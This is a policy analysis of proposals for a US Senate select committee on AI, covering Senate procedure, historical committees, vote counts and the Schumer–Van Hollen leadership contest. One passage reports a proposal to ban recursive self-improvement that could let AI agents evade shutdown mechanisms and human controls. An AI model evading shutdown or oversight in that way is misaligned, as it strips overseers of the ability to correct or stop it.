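A resolution to set up an investigation normally goes to two committees before it reaches the floor. Riddick's Senate Procedure records a 1949 ruling that these resolutions go first to the committee that handles the subject and then to the Rules Committee, which oversees spending from the Senate's own funds. For AI, the first committee would probably be Commerce, so the committee with the most AI work to lose would get the first chance to change or delay the resolution.

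The Rules Committee can also change the proposal. In 1976 it stripped a proposed permanent intelligence committee of the power to handle bills, and supporters had to restore that power in a floor compromise.

The Senate can skip both committees if no senator objects, and it has moved quickly when members thought a matter was urgent. It adopted the Watergate resolution two days after Sam Ervin submitted it, and the Church Committee resolution six days after its submission.

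The presiding officer can't end a filibuster by refusing to call on opponents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor* explains that any senator who asks for the floor when nobody holds it has a right to it. As with a bill, determined opponents could force two cloture votes, and the fight could take more than a week of floor time. A simple majority could then adopt the resolution.

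Opponents could also try to weaken the resolution with amendments. In 1973 Republicans tried to give the two parties equal seats on the Watergate committee and to extend its investigation to the 1964 and 1968 elections. They lost both votes and then supported the Watergate resolution. If a resolution contains several independent proposals, senators can vote on them separately, according to Riddick's Senate Procedure. A senator who wanted AI hearings but disliked subpoenas might try to get separate votes on the two, though the subpoena clause may depend too closely on the rest of the resolution to count as independent.

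Democrats would need to avoid amending the Senate's standing rules, including the jurisdictions of Commerce and Judiciary, because ending debate on a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. A separate order that applies despite the rules would not need that two-thirds vote. The Senate used such an order in 2021 to give the parties equal membership on its committees while the chamber was split 50–50. The order, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Procedure for the 117th Congress*, begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of rule XXV".

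### Members, money and staff

The Senate appoints members to most committees through separate resolutions. Each party proposes its own members, and the Senate has long approved them by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). But these resolutions are also open to debate, so a minority that lost the vote on creating an AI committee could filibuster the list of members.

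The founding resolution can prevent this by specifying who makes the appointments. The Watergate and Church resolutions gave the job to the president of the Senate, who had to act on the party leaders' recommendations. The president of the Senate is the vice president, currently a Republican. Democrats would probably prefer to give the job to the president pro tempore, by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator. Riddick's Senate Procedure lists that office as a usual alternative.

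Senate rules limit how many committees a senator can join and allow each senator to chair only one. If Cantwell becomes chair of Commerce, she cannot also chair the AI committee unless the resolution makes an exception. The Watergate resolution made one, and Ervin led that investigation while chairing the Government Operations Committee.

The money for a select committee comes from the contingent fund, which covers the Senate's internal expenses. The Watergate committee started with a spending limit of $500,000, which the Senate raised later in 1973 to $1 million (roughly $7 million in today's prices). The Church committee got $750,000 for its first seven months. Neither sum would pay for many AI researchers at market salaries. The Church resolution also barred the committee from paying above the normal Senate scale, but an AI resolution could omit that limit.

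Borrowing experts is cheaper, but a committee needs written approval from the Rules Committee to use a federal agency's staff. The Watergate resolution also required the agency's consent, and a similar clause would let the administration refuse to lend anyone from CAISI. The Government Accountability Office would be a safer source because it works for Congress and can assign an employee to a committee for up to a year.

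### What the resolution would have to settle

The biggest choice is whether the committee could send bills to the floor. A select committee has that authority only if the Senate grants it, so a resolution that didn't grant it would create a committee that could only investigate and recommend.

If the Senate wanted the select committee to handle bills, it would have to address the overlap with other committees. The rules for the Small Business Committee offer a model. When that committee approves a bill that also covers another committee's subject, the other chair can ask to review it before the Senate considers it. The Small Business chair can do the same when another committee's bill covers small business. Commerce or Armed Services could review an AI bill under a similar arrangement. The resolution would need to set a time limit for reviews, since a chair who disliked a bill could otherwise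 hold it indefinitely.

A select committee has subpoena power only if the Senate grants it. The Watergate resolution let the chair, Sam Ervin, issue subpoenas without a vote. The committee then adopted a rule that let either Ervin or his Republican vice chair, Howard Baker, authorize a subpoena, and either could ask the whole committee to decide instead. Baker could therefore start his own inquiries and force a vote on Ervin's subpoenas, but he couldn't block one if the four Democrats voted together. The same rule would be a good compromise for an AI committee, because it would give Republicans real influence without letting them protect the White House.

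Subpoenas would work better against AI companies than against the administration. If a company refuses to comply, the Senate can ask a federal court to order it to. The Senate did this in 2016, after a 96–0 vote, when the head of the classified-ads site Backpage defied a subpoena. The law that allows such suits largely excludes executive officials who refuse on official grounds. The Senate could refer an official for prosecution, but Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

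The Senate can also let a committee's staff question witnesses under oath with no senator present. According to the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, most of the select committees in its collection had this power. It would help an AI investigation because a technical expert on the staff could spend a day going through test results with an engineer, which no senator has time to do at a hearing. Committees can also grant immunity, which forces a witness to testify but stops prosecutors from using the testimony against that person. This can make it harder to convict the witness later. Oliver North and John Poindexter testified under immunity in the Iran-Contra investigation of 1987, and appeals courts later overturned their convictions because of that testimony.

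The Church resolution is the better model for handling classified material. It gave the committee direct access to information held by any federal agency, regardless of other Senate committees' jurisdiction. Staff needed security clearances, at a level the committee set for each person. The committee also had to make rules against leaks, and staff had to agree not to take payment for books, articles or speeches about the investigation.

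An AI committee would hold commercial secrets as well, such as details of how a lab trains its models. Senate committees must normally meet in public, but a majority can vote to close a meeting for specific reasons, including national defense and certain trade secrets. Members must vote in open session, and each vote can close meetings on the same subject for no more than 14 days. A committee could still hear too much in private, but these rules would make it harder to repeat Schumer's closed forums without anyone having to defend the decision.

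Finally, the resolution could set an end date. The Watergate committee had to report by February 28, 1974, and close three months later. A deadline pushes members to finish, but it also encourages anyone withholding documents to wait. The Senate addressed this in 1974 by extending the committee's life in case its lawsuit for President Richard Nixon's tapes was still in progress.

### A sketch of an AI resolution

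A resolution that combined the main requests from Hickenlooper, Gallego and Luján might contain these clauses:

1. The Senate establishes a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to investigate the testing and security of frontier models, their use in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the automation of AI research.
2. The committee has seven Democrats and six Republicans. The president pro tempore appoints them on the party leaders' recommendations and includes members of Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services, Banking and Intelligence. Their service does not count toward the usual limits.
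3. The Democratic members choose a chair and the Republican members choose a vice chair. Either may authorize a subpoena or ask the committee to vote on it.
4. Staff may take sworn testimony, and those with clearances may see classified material from any agency. The committee must protect both classified information and trade secrets.
5. The committee may send bills on frontier models to the floor after any standing committee with a claim to part of the bill has had 30 days to review it.
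6. The committee may spend up to a stated amount from the contingent fund, and Republicans control one-third of the money for staff.
7. The committee publishes its first legislative recommendations by July 31, 2027. It expires on December 31, 2028 unless the Senate renews it.

The party split roughly matches the new Senate, since 56% of 13 seats is a little over seven. Thirteen members would be slightly more than usual. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration found that most special investigations had between seven and twelve members, because a small group can concentrate better. But it accepted that overlapping jurisdictions can justify a larger group, and AI clearly falls under the jurisdiction of several committees.

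Clause 5, which would make the committee resemble the bill-writing body that Gallego described in November, would probably cause the most trouble. Without that clause, the committee would be close to the one in Hickenlooper's letter, which complements the other committees, and fewer chairs would have a reason to resist.

### Counting the votes

The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that all 56 members of the Democratic caucus support the committee.

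| Route | Votes needed | Result without Republicans | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No objection from any senator | One objection blocks it | None may object |
| Ordinary resolution, ending debate | 60 | Fails | 4 |
| Ordinary resolution, final vote | 51 | Passes | 0 |
| Change to the standing rules, ending debate | 67 | Fails | 11 |
| New subcommittee within Commerce | Majority of that committee | Passes if its Democrats agree | 0 |

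If three Democratic chairs voted against cloture to protect their own committees, supporters would need seven Republican votes. On the final vote, five Democrats could defect and the resolution would still pass 51–49. If a sixth defected, the Republican vice president could break the tie.

In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) made the same calculation for overriding a presidential veto, which would also take 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. Philip Wallach, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, told him that coalitions of that size no longer looked inconceivable. But a separate order needs only four Republicans, so there is no reason to seek 11.

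Democrats could in theory lower the threshold by weakening the filibuster. Greene (2026) reported in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* that the party was divided over this. Creating a committee would be an odd reason to start that dispute, especially since a simple majority couldn't override a Trump veto of an AI law.

The Senate would have a better opportunity in January, when it has to name its committees' new members and the leaders could negotiate an AI committee as part of the same package. Republicans want committee seats too, which gives them a reason to agree. But committee members keep their places until the Senate appoints their successors. In 2021, this left Republicans in charge of committees for about two weeks after Democrats had taken control of the Senate, while the leaders argued over terms. If Democrats' push for an AI committee caused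 a similar dispute in 2027, it could delay their control of every committee.

If Republicans refused, Democrats could create an AI subcommittee inside the Commerce Committee without a floor vote, and the full committee already has subpoena power. Hickenlooper is also well placed to chair the existing technology subcommittee, where he could begin AI hearings in January. But a Commerce subcommittee's members would all come from that committee, and it would have a weak claim to investigate military uses or export controls.

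The Senate has sometimes solved that problem by adding senators from other committees. In 1980 it put members of the Foreign Relations Committee on a special Judiciary subcommittee that investigated dealings between President Jimmy Carter's brother Billy and Libya. It did so by unanimous consent, so a similar subcommittee on AI would again need Republican cooperation.

### What earlier committees achieved

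The most famous precedent is the Watergate committee, which the Senate created on February 7, 1973, by voting 77–0 for Senate Resolution 60. Its four Democrats and three Republicans were to investigate the 1972 presidential campaign. Their televised hearings that summer showed the public how far the White House had gone to hide its part in the break-in at the Democratic Party's offices.

The committee's most important discovery came from a staff interview. In July 1973 Donald Sanders, a lawyer on the Republican staff, asked the former White House aide Alexander Butterfield whether there were recordings of the president's conversations. Butterfield said there were, and repeated it in public three days later. The committee subpoenaed the tapes and sued Nixon when he refused to hand them over.

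The committee lost its suit for the tapes in May 1974, when a federal appeals court ruled that it had not shown enough need for them, partly because the House Judiciary Committee already had copies of most of them. The special prosecutor won his own case for a larger set that July, and Nixon resigned in August. The committee had found the evidence that ended his presidency but could not obtain it. Later that year Congress passed a campaign finance law that created the Federal Election Commission. The commission still exists, but the Supreme Court struck down the law's limits on campaign spending in 1976.

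The Church committee is a closer precedent for an AI committee, because much of its evidence was secret and technical. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to create it on January 27, 1975, under Senate Resolution 21. It had six Democrats and five Republicans. It revealed CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders and an FBI program to disrupt domestic political groups. It also found that telegraph companies had for decades given the National Security Agency copies of international telegrams. The companies had kept this from their customers, and few people in Congress had known about it.

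The committee could not turn its recommendations into bills, but the Senate acted on the main one within weeks. On May 19, 1976, it voted 72–22 for Senate Resolution 400, which created the permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires the government to get a special court's approval for certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States. The Judiciary and Intelligence committees both worked on the bill, and Hickenlooper hopes an AI committee would work with the standing committees in much the same way.

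The Intelligence Committee has the features an AI committee would need to last. It can send bills to the floor, and it helps write the annual law authorizing intelligence spending. Its founders dealt with overlap with other committees by reserving seats for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary. The majority has only one more seat than the minority, however large its margin in the full Senate, and the vice chair comes from the minority.

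Making a committee permanent hasn't guaranteed good oversight, though. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the administration began monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants, and for years told only a few members of Congress. An AI committee could face the same problem if officials or companies decided which of its members to inform.

The Year 2000 committee was the first of these to deal with a computer problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. On April 2, 1998, the Senate adopted Senate Resolution 208 by unanimous consent, setting up a special committee of four Republicans and three Democrats, plus the two leaders of the Appropriations Committee as nonvoting members. The committee had no power over bills.

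Its chair, Robert Bennett, and vice chair, Christopher Dodd, held hearings on individual industries, including electricity, banking and health care. Bennett also introduced a bill that went through the Judiciary Committee and became the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act in October 1998. The act gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their computer problems. The special committee published its final report on February 29, 2000, and closed.

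Few systems failed on January 1, 2000. It's hard to know how much credit the committee deserves, because companies and agencies had already begun expensive repairs, and several countries that had prepared much less also had few failures. Still, the committee helped get a useful law passed within seven months without writing bills itself. AI would be harder to address, because the Year 2000 problem had a known date and most companies wanted to fix it.

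The House Select Committee on the Climate Crisis had less power than any of the Senate committees. It could not handle bills or issue subpoenas, though it could recommend subpoenas to other committees. Democrats created it on January 3, 2019, in House Resolution 6, a rules package that passed 234–197, mostly along party lines. It had six Republicans and nine Democrats, including Luján, who was then in the House.

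In June 2020 the committee's Democratic majority published a plan with more than 700 recommendations. In its final report in 2022, the committee counted more than 300 that had become law, many of them in that year's Inflation Reduction Act. That is more than one might expect from such a weak committee, but the count doesn't show that the committee caused those laws. Many of the ideas were already popular among Democrats, and Schumer negotiated the final act with Senator Joe Manchin. The act also passed as a budget bill with no Republican votes, and most AI safety rules could not pass that way. When Republicans took the House in January 2023, they let the committee end.

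| Committee | Founding vote | Members | Could send bills to the floor | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watergate | 77–0 | 7 | No | 1973–1974 |
| Church | 82–4 | 11 | No | 1975–1976 |
| Intelligence | 72–22 | 15 | Yes | Since 1976 |
| Year 2000 | Unanimous consent | 7 voting | No | 1998–2000 |
| Climate Crisis (House) | 234–197 | 15 | No | 2019–2023 |

### Which features went with lasting results?

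All four Senate committees began with support from both parties. The House climate committee lacked that support and ended as soon as the House majority changed. This supports Gallego's and Luján's preference for a bipartisan committee over one designed to help Democrats. But the Senate adopted the Watergate resolution unanimously because senators of both parties could see that something serious had happened, and the same scandal later created the pressure for reform. Broad support may therefore have been more a sign of favorable conditions than a cause of the results.

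Senate committees split evenly between the parties have a mixed record. In 1991 the Senate set up a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to investigate whether American prisoners were still alive in Southeast Asia. Its members produced a single final report, which found no compelling evidence that any were. The report helped clear the way for diplomatic relations with Vietnam. Another evenly divided committee studied the FBI's undercover operations in 1982, but Congress never passed the law it proposed.

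The power to write bills seems less important than Gallego's November proposal implies. The Watergate, Church and Year 2000 committees all contributed to laws without it, though they needed another committee willing to take up their ideas. The Senate's 2024 AI roadmap also depended on other committees, and no law on frontier models resulted. The Intelligence Committee is the only one of the five that could send bills to the floor and the only one that still exists, but a single case can't show that it lasted because it had that power.

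Five committees are too few to separate the effect of any one feature from the others. They are also mostly famous, and a fair test would have to include the many special Senate investigations that few people remember. Individual events are better evidence. The Butterfield interview shows what skilled staff can find, and it is a good reason to give the minority its own investigators. The telegrams show that a committee with access to secrets can uncover arrangements between companies and the government that ordinary hearings had missed.

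The Watergate committee took almost 17 months to produce its final report, and the Church committee took 15. Both missed their original deadlines. An AI committee that started in January 2027 and worked at the same pace would finish between April and June 2028, during a presidential campaign. It could publish recommendations earlier, as Gallego wants, but it would have to write them before it finished investigating.

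## How did Schumer and Van Hollen answer?

Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper within three days. His three-page plan included a committee on AI, but not the kind Hickenlooper had raised. Schumer does not appear to have replied publicly or said whether he wants a select committee. His spokesperson promised that AI would be a top priority, but the agenda Schumer announced on December 7, after winning, leaves AI regulation until later in 2027.

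### Van Hollen's press conference

Van Hollen was already campaigning on AI when Hickenlooper's letter came out. That day, November 19, he held a press conference at the Capitol and called for mandatory safeguards on AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) described this as one of the clearest policy differences so far between the two candidates.

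Van Hollen also wanted to change how the Senate works so that powerful companies could not block a vote on a bill indefinitely. "The Senate moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI's risks, he said. This was a criticism of Schumer, who had led the Democrats throughout that period.

Van Hollen's criticism became more pointed when he later gave Hickenlooper the example of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over their rivals'. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 16–6 in January 2022, when Schumer was majority leader, but Schumer never held a floor vote on it. The bill's sponsors thought they had 60 votes, but Schumer's office doubted it. Van Hollen wrote of bills with broad support in both parties, "One person should not have the power to stop it." This seems to refer to Schumer,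 but it could also describe a single senator who objects to a request for unanimous consent, as Cruz did to Warner's AI bill in September.

A majority leader could fix much of this without changing any rules, by promising a vote on every bill that clears its committee with support from both parties. Keeping that promise would take floor time and sometimes force members of the leader's own party into votes they would rather avoid, which is partly why leaders don't make it.

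### Van Hollen's reply to Hickenlooper

Van Hollen dated his reply November 22 and had posted it on X by the next day. He divided his plan into three "buckets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), a blog post that quotes the letter at length.

First, he would immediately move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate. On affordability, he wanted to protect families and small businesses from the electricity costs of data centers, and to crack down on AI-assisted scams. On national security, he wanted stronger export controls. On safety, he called for "mandatory, independent evaluation of leading AI companies' models and practices". That demand is firmer than Hickenlooper's request to "support" third-party evaluation, which a voluntary program could satisfy.

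Van Hollen also wanted developers to be liable for "risks created by their internal development", including models they never plan to release. This would cover internal research, which rules that apply only at release would miss. But he didn't explain how a company would be liable for a risk. American courts usually require a plaintiff to have been injured, so enforcing his proposal may require fines from a regulator as well as lawsuits.

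Second, Van Hollen would create a bipartisan joint committee of senators and House members to coordinate the response to AI. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported that Van Hollen wanted the committee to hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan legislation, because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate.

Third, he would "empower Committees to exercise critical oversight", though he gave less detail on this part. The standing committees can already hold hearings and issue subpoenas, so a leader could mainly add money, staff and political support when a company or the White House resists.

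Accounts of Van Hollen's position on recursive self-improvement differ. Giella reported that he wanted legislation to prohibit the kind that could let AI agents evade shutdown mechanisms and other human controls. Bot Mutiny quotes a passage in which he asks only that the joint committee "urgently examine whether to prohibit" it. The quotation is better evidence than the paraphrase, and it shows that he was open to a ban but had not committed to one. That position is very close to Hickenlooper's, who asked senators to "consider" a ban. Van Hollen also gave this urgent question to a committee that did not exist and would take time to set up, when Commerce could start examining it in January.

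His timetable was more ambitious than his position on self-improvement. He wrote that senators should "work to enact basic safety measures in the first 100 days", which would end in mid-April 2027. Enacting them by then would require at least four Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

Van Hollen didn't attach bill text to the plan, name an agency to enforce it or say what the penalties would be. He could have strengthened it by citing Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which already had a Republican sponsor and required the kind of evaluation he described. Still, Hickenlooper had asked the candidates for their plans, and Van Hollen's took a position on most of the issues Hickenlooper had raised.

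### How would a joint committee differ from a select committee?

Unlike a Senate select committee, a joint committee needs the House's agreement. This usually takes a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt and the president doesn't sign. Senators can filibuster that resolution too, so Van Hollen's committee would need four Republican votes in the Senate, as Hickenlooper's would, plus a majority in the House.

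Winning the House vote might be easier than settling the committee's details. Democrats will control the chamber from January, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, called on lawmakers in September to "act urgently" on AI, according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). But the two chambers would still have to agree on the committee's size, its jurisdiction and which chamber would supply the chair. House committee chairs would also have their own work to protect, as Senate chairs would.

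A joint committee's main advantage is that it would involve the House early. Several technology measures, including the Senate's children's online safety package, passed the Senate but not the House. If senators and representatives had written them together, they could have learned much sooner what the House would accept. Even an excellent AI bill from a Senate select committee might stall in the same way.

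Whether a joint committee could prevent this depends on its powers. Most joint committees today, including the Joint Economic Committee, cannot send bills to the floor. In June 2024 the Joint Economic Committee held a hearing on AI with four expert witnesses, on subjects from health care paperwork to training language models on the Energy Department's scientific data. *Joint Hearing on “Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth”* (Miller, 2024) lists Martin Heinrich, a Democratic senator, as chair and David Schweikert, a Republican representative, as vice chair. The two parties and the two chambers can evidently share such a committee, but its members could only pass on what they learned to committees that write laws.

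Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan who backed Van Hollen, favors a stronger model. Newsweek reported that she wants a bipartisan AI safety committee of both chambers modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. That committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no party could hold more than five of each chamber's nine seats. It could send bills to the floor of both chambers, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". An AI committee with a similar right to information could learn about dangerous models without first knowing what to subpoena.

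The atomic energy committee also shows what can go wrong when one small group handles a whole technology. Its members had the secrets and the expertise, so the rest of Congress found it hard to challenge them. Critics complained that the members had come to promote nuclear power as well as oversee it, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

Hickenlooper's and Van Hollen's ideas seem compatible, given how the joint committee on atomic energy began. In October 1945 the Senate set up its own special committee on the subject. That committee wrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the joint committee. Senators could do the same with AI by starting a select committee in early 2027 and letting it work out whether a joint committee should replace it.

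In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the threat from automated AI research is serious and urgent enough to justify a temporary committee of both chambers.

In 2011 Congress passed a law creating the best-known joint select committee. Its six senators and six representatives, evenly split between the parties, had to find a way to reduce the federal deficit. If a majority of the 12 agreed on a bill, both chambers had to vote on it without amendments, and senators could not filibuster it. The members failed to agree, so Congress never used this unusual procedure. With the same guarantee, an AI committee's bill could pass the Senate without 60 votes. But a law creating that committee would itself need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and Republicans would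 have little reason to give up their filibuster in advance unless they had half the committee's seats.

Enforcing subpoenas could also be more complicated for a joint committee. The law that lets the Senate ask a court to enforce a subpoena covers the Senate's own committees, so Congress would probably have to specify how a joint committee could take a company to court.

The select committee is the better choice for starting investigations quickly. A joint committee is worth the extra negotiation mainly if Congress lets it write bills, because it could then deal with disagreements between the chambers that a Senate committee cannot settle.

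### Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Van Hollen also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which would work for Congress, independent of the executive branch. Congress created the original office in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. By the 1990s it had about 140 staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, supervised it. In 1995, after Republicans under Newt Gingrich won the House, Congress stopped funding it.

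Two months before Van Hollen's letter, Moran (2026) argued in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild this expertise. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that lawmakers shouldn't have to rely solely on "the sparknotes from a salesman". Senators at Schumer's Insight Forums had much the same problem.

The office would meet some of the need for "resources" that Hickenlooper gave as a reason for a select committee. It could also serve every committee, so Armed Services and Judiciary would not each have to hire people who understand frontier models. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again, though the president would have to sign the spending bill.

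The old office often took a year or more over a major study. A report on frontier models that took that long would describe systems that companies had already replaced, so a new office would have to produce much shorter assessments, perhaps within weeks of a major release. It could advise an AI committee well, but it would be a poor substitute for one because it could not make a company's executives testify under oath.

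### Schumer's answer

The closest Schumer came to replying was a statement his spokesperson gave to *Newsweek*, which published it on November 23 in an article on Van Hollen's plan. The spokesperson said that Schumer had been working for months with incoming Democratic committee chairs and others in the caucus on an ambitious AI agenda, so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson also said that Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were preparing "comprehensive legislation" on its risks to national security, workers and consumers, while keeping the United States at the forefront of innovation. As Giella reported it, the statement did not commit Schumer to a particular rule or a new committee.

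By December, Schumer had received at least three public requests for a select committee from senators in his own caucus, including Luján's appeal and the letter that Senator Gallego's office announced in September. He may well have discussed the idea privately with those senators.

His reliance on the incoming chairs suggests that he would rather leave AI with the standing committees. The chairs would have the most to lose from a select committee that wrote bills, and he needed their votes on December 1. They will also control the committees that handle most AI bills, and a proposal they have helped to write is less likely to stall there.

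However, Schumer has accepted the main argument for a separate body before. His Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote in its 2024 roadmap that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee". The group aimed to "complement" the usual committee process, the same word Hickenlooper used for his select committee. Supporting a committee that investigates and recommends would not contradict anything Schumer has said, but he would find it much harder to accept one that took bills away from his chairs.

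### The vote on December 1

Before the vote, most of the caucus did not say publicly whom they supported. A tracker called The 29th Vote, which Giella cited, counted 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three who opposed Schumer without choosing an alternative, and 31 whose position was unclear.

Schumer won the secret ballot 38–12, according to two people familiar with the result, cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). That total covers 50 of the 56 members, and it was unclear whether the other six were absent or abstained. Their votes could not have changed the result, because even with all six Van Hollen would have had 18, 11 short of the 29 he needed.

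AI probably had little to do with the outcome. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by MPR News, that Schumer and Van Hollen agree on most issues and argued mainly about whether the party needed a new leader after its election wins. Schumer's allies pointed to his campaign strategy and his experience in dealing with Trump. Some senators wanted a younger, more dynamic messenger, while others complained of few chances to advance during his long leadership. Sanders, who wants much stricter AI rules than either candidate proposed, said he backed Van Hollen because voters had asked for change.

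AI may have changed a few votes, but nobody outside the caucus can tell, because members did not have to reveal their choice or their reasons. Both candidates had promised to regulate AI, so the result was not a rejection of regulation. Schumer had nine more votes than he needed and could have won without Hickenlooper, which was a poor result for anyone who hoped to use a single vote as leverage.

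The complaint about advancement may help the select committee more than Van Hollen's campaign did. MPR News reported that some senators had withheld public support while they negotiated for committee assignments or leadership positions. A new committee would let Schumer offer another chair and several prominent seats, including to newly elected senators who would otherwise wait years for an important post.

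Van Hollen appeared beside Schumer after the vote and promised to work with him. He said the caucus agreed that it had to change how the Senate does business, and he predicted that it would. He did not need to be leader to pursue his joint committee, because any senator can introduce the resolution, but only a leader could have promised it floor time.

### Schumer's agenda for 2027

Schumer set out his plans in a floor speech and an Associated Press interview on December 7, the day after he announced that he would retire when his term ends in January 2029. He divided them into bills for the first 100 days, more complicated bills for later in 2027, and long-term ideas for a future Democratic president.

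*Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda* (Rainey, 2026) lists six items in the first group, none of them about AI: a higher minimum wage, an end to the war with Iran, the reversal of Republican cuts to Medicaid, renewed health insurance tax credits, the repeal of Trump's tariffs and a ban on stock trading by lawmakers. Schumer called these "simple things that you can draft, things that we can get done."

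AI regulation is at the top of the second group, according to Rainey. The Associated Press' *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading* (2026) also lists in this group expanding Medicaid for children and Medicare for the elderly, and perhaps breaking up monopolies in the food industry. Schumer called these "medium-term" bills, which need more time to draft and go through committees.

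| | Hickenlooper's letter | Van Hollen's reply | Schumer's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A plan on day one | Basic safety measures in the first 100 days, as a goal | Bills later in 2027 |
| Testing of models | Support third-party evaluation | Require independent evaluation | No specific rule announced |
| Recursive self-improvement | Consider a ban | Have the joint committee examine a ban | No specific rule announced |
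| New committee | Consider a Senate select committee | Create a joint committee with the House | None announced |

Hickenlooper had asked for a plan on day one, not a law, so Schumer's agenda doesn't necessarily conflict with his request. Schumer's committee chairs could hold hearings and draft bills from January, as his spokesperson's promise to "hit the ground running" implies, and bring the results to the floor in the autumn. But by December 7, Schumer had put AI on the schedule without saying publicly what the rules should be. Unless he provides those details by January 3, when the new Congress opens, Hickenlooper will not have the plan he asked for.

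Democrats have a reasonable case for waiting. They disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether to preempt state laws, and a rushed vote could expose those divisions without producing a law. They also need Republican partners, who may want time to negotiate. If the Senate passed a weak bill in February, many members might feel they had dealt with AI and lose interest in a stronger one.

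Schumer's distinction between simple and complicated bills works less well for AI than it first appears. A bill can be simple to draft and still have little chance of becoming law. Repealing Trump's tariffs would probably require overriding his veto, and raising the minimum wage would need at least four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill needs the same number, but it already has one Republican supporter and its text is finished. Schumer could add it, or a narrower bill on reporting serious incidents, to the first 100 days and leave preemption and liability for later.

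Delay would also mean that any new rules took effect later. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in December 2027, they would start in June 2029, five months after Trump's term ends, and the next administration would be responsible for the regular testing of models.

Schumer's timetable weakens the objection that a select committee would delay legislation. The main bills are due later in 2027, so the committee could spend the spring questioning companies and still deliver recommendations by July, roughly the deadline Gallego proposed. The incoming chairs might reply that they have already spent months on the same work.

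## Why did other senators doubt the idea, and how strong are their objections?

Senators from both parties expressed doubts within a day of the letter. The Associated Press reported on November 20 that Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee in January, wanted to know which subjects the new committee would take. Other incoming Democratic chairs feared that the new committee would complicate work they had been doing for years. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until the new Congress opens, said it "makes no sense" to move the issue away from the existing committees.

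All of these senators have a committee to protect, but they also know better than most what a new committee might disrupt. Wyden is hard to accuse of neglecting AI, because he has sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019. The bill would make companies assess the automated systems they use for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. He also asked a question about the idea rather than opposing it.

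At least five members of the incoming caucus have publicly supported a new committee. Hickenlooper, Gallego and Luján suggested one inside the Senate, while Van Hollen and Elissa Slotkin want to include the House. Slotkin has since gone much further on policy. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reported that she wants an immediate pause on building advanced models and data centers. She also said Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing", and that criticism won't help her recruit them for a bipartisan committee.

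A well-drafted resolution could answer Wyden's question, limit duplicated work and settle who writes the bills. But it couldn't make the other chairs cooperate, stop a leader from using the committee as an excuse to wait, or guarantee that hearings lead to a law.

### Which subjects would it take?

The letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office does not answer Wyden. Gallego's list of subjects shows why Wyden might worry. According to Senator Gallego's office, the list includes AI's effect on "American workers and the economy". A committee that studied this seriously would soon consider unemployment benefits and taxes on AI companies' profits, both of which the Finance Committee handles.

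The simplest solution is to confine the new committee to frontier models. It would then need to take over only some of the existing committees' AI work.

| Subject | Committee that handles it now | Would a frontier-model committee need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards for models | Commerce | Yes |
| Military use of AI | Armed Services | Only the security of the models |
| Foreign spying on AI labs | Intelligence | Yes, shared |
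| Chip exports | Banking | Perhaps, shared |
| Copyright and competition | Judiciary | No |
| Taxes, Medicare and unemployment benefits | Finance | No |
| Deepfakes in elections | Rules | No |
| Energy policy for data centers | Energy and Natural Resources | No |

The resolution could list the "yes" subjects and state that everything else stays with its current committee. Wyden would have little to object to, and most of the other chairs would lose nothing. But the new committee would have no say over jobs, energy bills or water, which Hickenlooper raises first and voters complain about most. That might disappoint a senator who wanted the committee to show voters that Democrats were dealing with AI.

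Even a careful list would leave some disputes. The Senate normally sends a whole bill to the committee with the strongest claim to its main subject, so senators write bills to steer them toward friendly committees. If the AI committee could receive bills, a sponsor who expected trouble in Commerce could rewrite a bill on AI products to focus mainly on frontier models. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on where bills should go, would have to judge such cases one at a time.

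### Would it duplicate work?

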